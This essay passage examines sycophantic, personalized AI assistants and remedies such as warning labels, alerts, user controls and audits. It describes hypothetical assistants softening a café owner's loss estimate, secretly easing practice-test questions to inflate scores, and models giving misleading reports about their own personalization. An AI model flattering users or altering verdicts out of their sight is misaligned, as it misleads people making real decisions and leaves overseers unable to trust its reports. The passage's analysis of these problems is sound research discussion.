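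With the business plan, the assistant can change its tone without changing its verdict. Suppose a woman opening a café has $60,000 and expects monthly costs of $15,000 and sales of $10,000. At a loss of $5,000 a month, her money would last a year. The assistant estimates sales at only $3,000, in which case it would last five months. It could tell her this kindly. But if it has learned that she dislikes criticism and writes only that sales "may take a while to build", she may sign a lease she would otherwise have refused. By contrast, an *XCOM 2* player misled by false odds loses, at worst, some progress in a game.

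Softer criticism doesn't always lead to worse work. In half of Naveed and Fain's study, people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The final emails were no better after feedback from the accurate version than from the sycophantic ones. But people can largely tell whether a short complaint makes its point, whereas the café owner needs advice because she can't see the flaw in her plan.

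A practice test is partly a game. Reiland compares taking a practice GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, to playing practice matches of chess, and taking one purely for fun to doing a crossword. Easier questions can keep a struggling student going, but they can mislead her if she uses her score to decide whether she is ready for the exam. For example, a student might answer 50 percent of exam-level questions correctly and 90 percent of easier ones. If the assistant makes half of a 40-question test easier without telling her, she will get 10 + 18 = 28 right, or 70 percent, although she would score about 50 percent in the exam. The assistant could keep the easier questions and report her scores on the two sets separately.

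These cases support a narrower conclusion than the original argument did. An assistant may adapt its wording without announcing every change, as long as the company discloses the practice and the user can reverse it. It shouldn't secretly alter facts, verdicts or scores that the user will use to make a decision, even if she would prefer the altered version.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a general notice that an assistant may flatter its users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such a notice with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

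Identifying the chatbot as AI, as most chatbot laws require, had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made them less inclined to return to the chatbot. But neither warning reliably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

This failure is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. They estimated that the warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, with margins of error that reach 0.19 and 0.20. A modest benefit is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

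In theory, people who expect flattery can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this explains their results, and weekly AI users did benefit more from the chatbot, in that their choices moved closer together. However, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how much. She quickly sees through heavy flattery, but generally still falls into false beliefs more often than with a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to her opinions.

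Personal adaptation makes inflated ratings harder to correct for. If an assistant adds two points out of ten to its rating of every business plan, a user who knows this can subtract two. If it adds nothing for half its users and four points for the rest, a notice could accurately state the average of two points, but subtracting two would leave the first group's ratings two points too low and the second group's two points too high.

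Notifying users when a change happens avoids this problem if the software can detect the change. That is easy when a company switches models, as Anthropic now does openly with Fable. It is much harder when a model has learned to soften its criticism, because there is no switch to detect. The company can't safely rely on the model's reports about itself, either. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models write personalized answers from three facts about a user, then sort their own claims about the user into categories such as grounded, stereotyped and fabricated. It concluded that this kind of self-monitoring is misleading.

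TalkTuner offers an alternative. It reads the model's internal activity and alerts the user when the model's picture of them changes. Even a wrong reading could be informative, as when one man saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. But TalkTuner covered only four traits and didn't measure flattery, and the study didn't test the alerts separately from the rest of the design.

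User control lets people reject an adaptation as well as see it. Participants in the TalkTuner study rated their wish to use its controls at 6 out of 7 on average, though most were students or researchers and may have been unusually curious. People also improvise their own controls. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who test it with flawed arguments, compare its answers with other assistants' answers, and write standing instructions against flattery.

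Letting users change settings doesn't fix the underlying fault. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the best settings "didn't actually match my profile". Users may also choose flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the accurate version, so many might turn off a setting for accuracy, and a friend waiting for a user's apology has no say in that choice.

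An outside audit can find differences that no single user could see. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time if they had no information about a user, but 35 percent of the time in people's own accounts. Different recommendations may suit different people, but the answers from people's accounts also varied more on two medical questions that had a single correct answer, and that variation is harder to defend.

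Recruiting hundreds of real users is slow, so auditors often simulate them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has language models act as people with an assigned age, gender, home city, education and political type. The simulated users that Wang and colleagues tried were only a rough substitute for real ones. Adding someone's past conversations produced less variety than real accounts did, while adding a written profile tended to produce more. Wang and colleagues therefore ask companies to give researchers realistic user profiles and explain how personalization works. This access would let different auditors repeat a test, which nobody could do with EA's private demonstration to the FIFA plaintiffs.

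Auditors could test for softened criticism by submitting the café plan on behalf of many invented owners who differ only in how well they seem to take bad news. If the five-month estimate appeared mostly in answers to owners who seemed to take it well, that would be good evidence that the assistant was adapting its verdict. The company could then retrain it. The real owner would still need a record of her own conversation, and someone to tell her what the assistant had left out, to know whether it had misled her.
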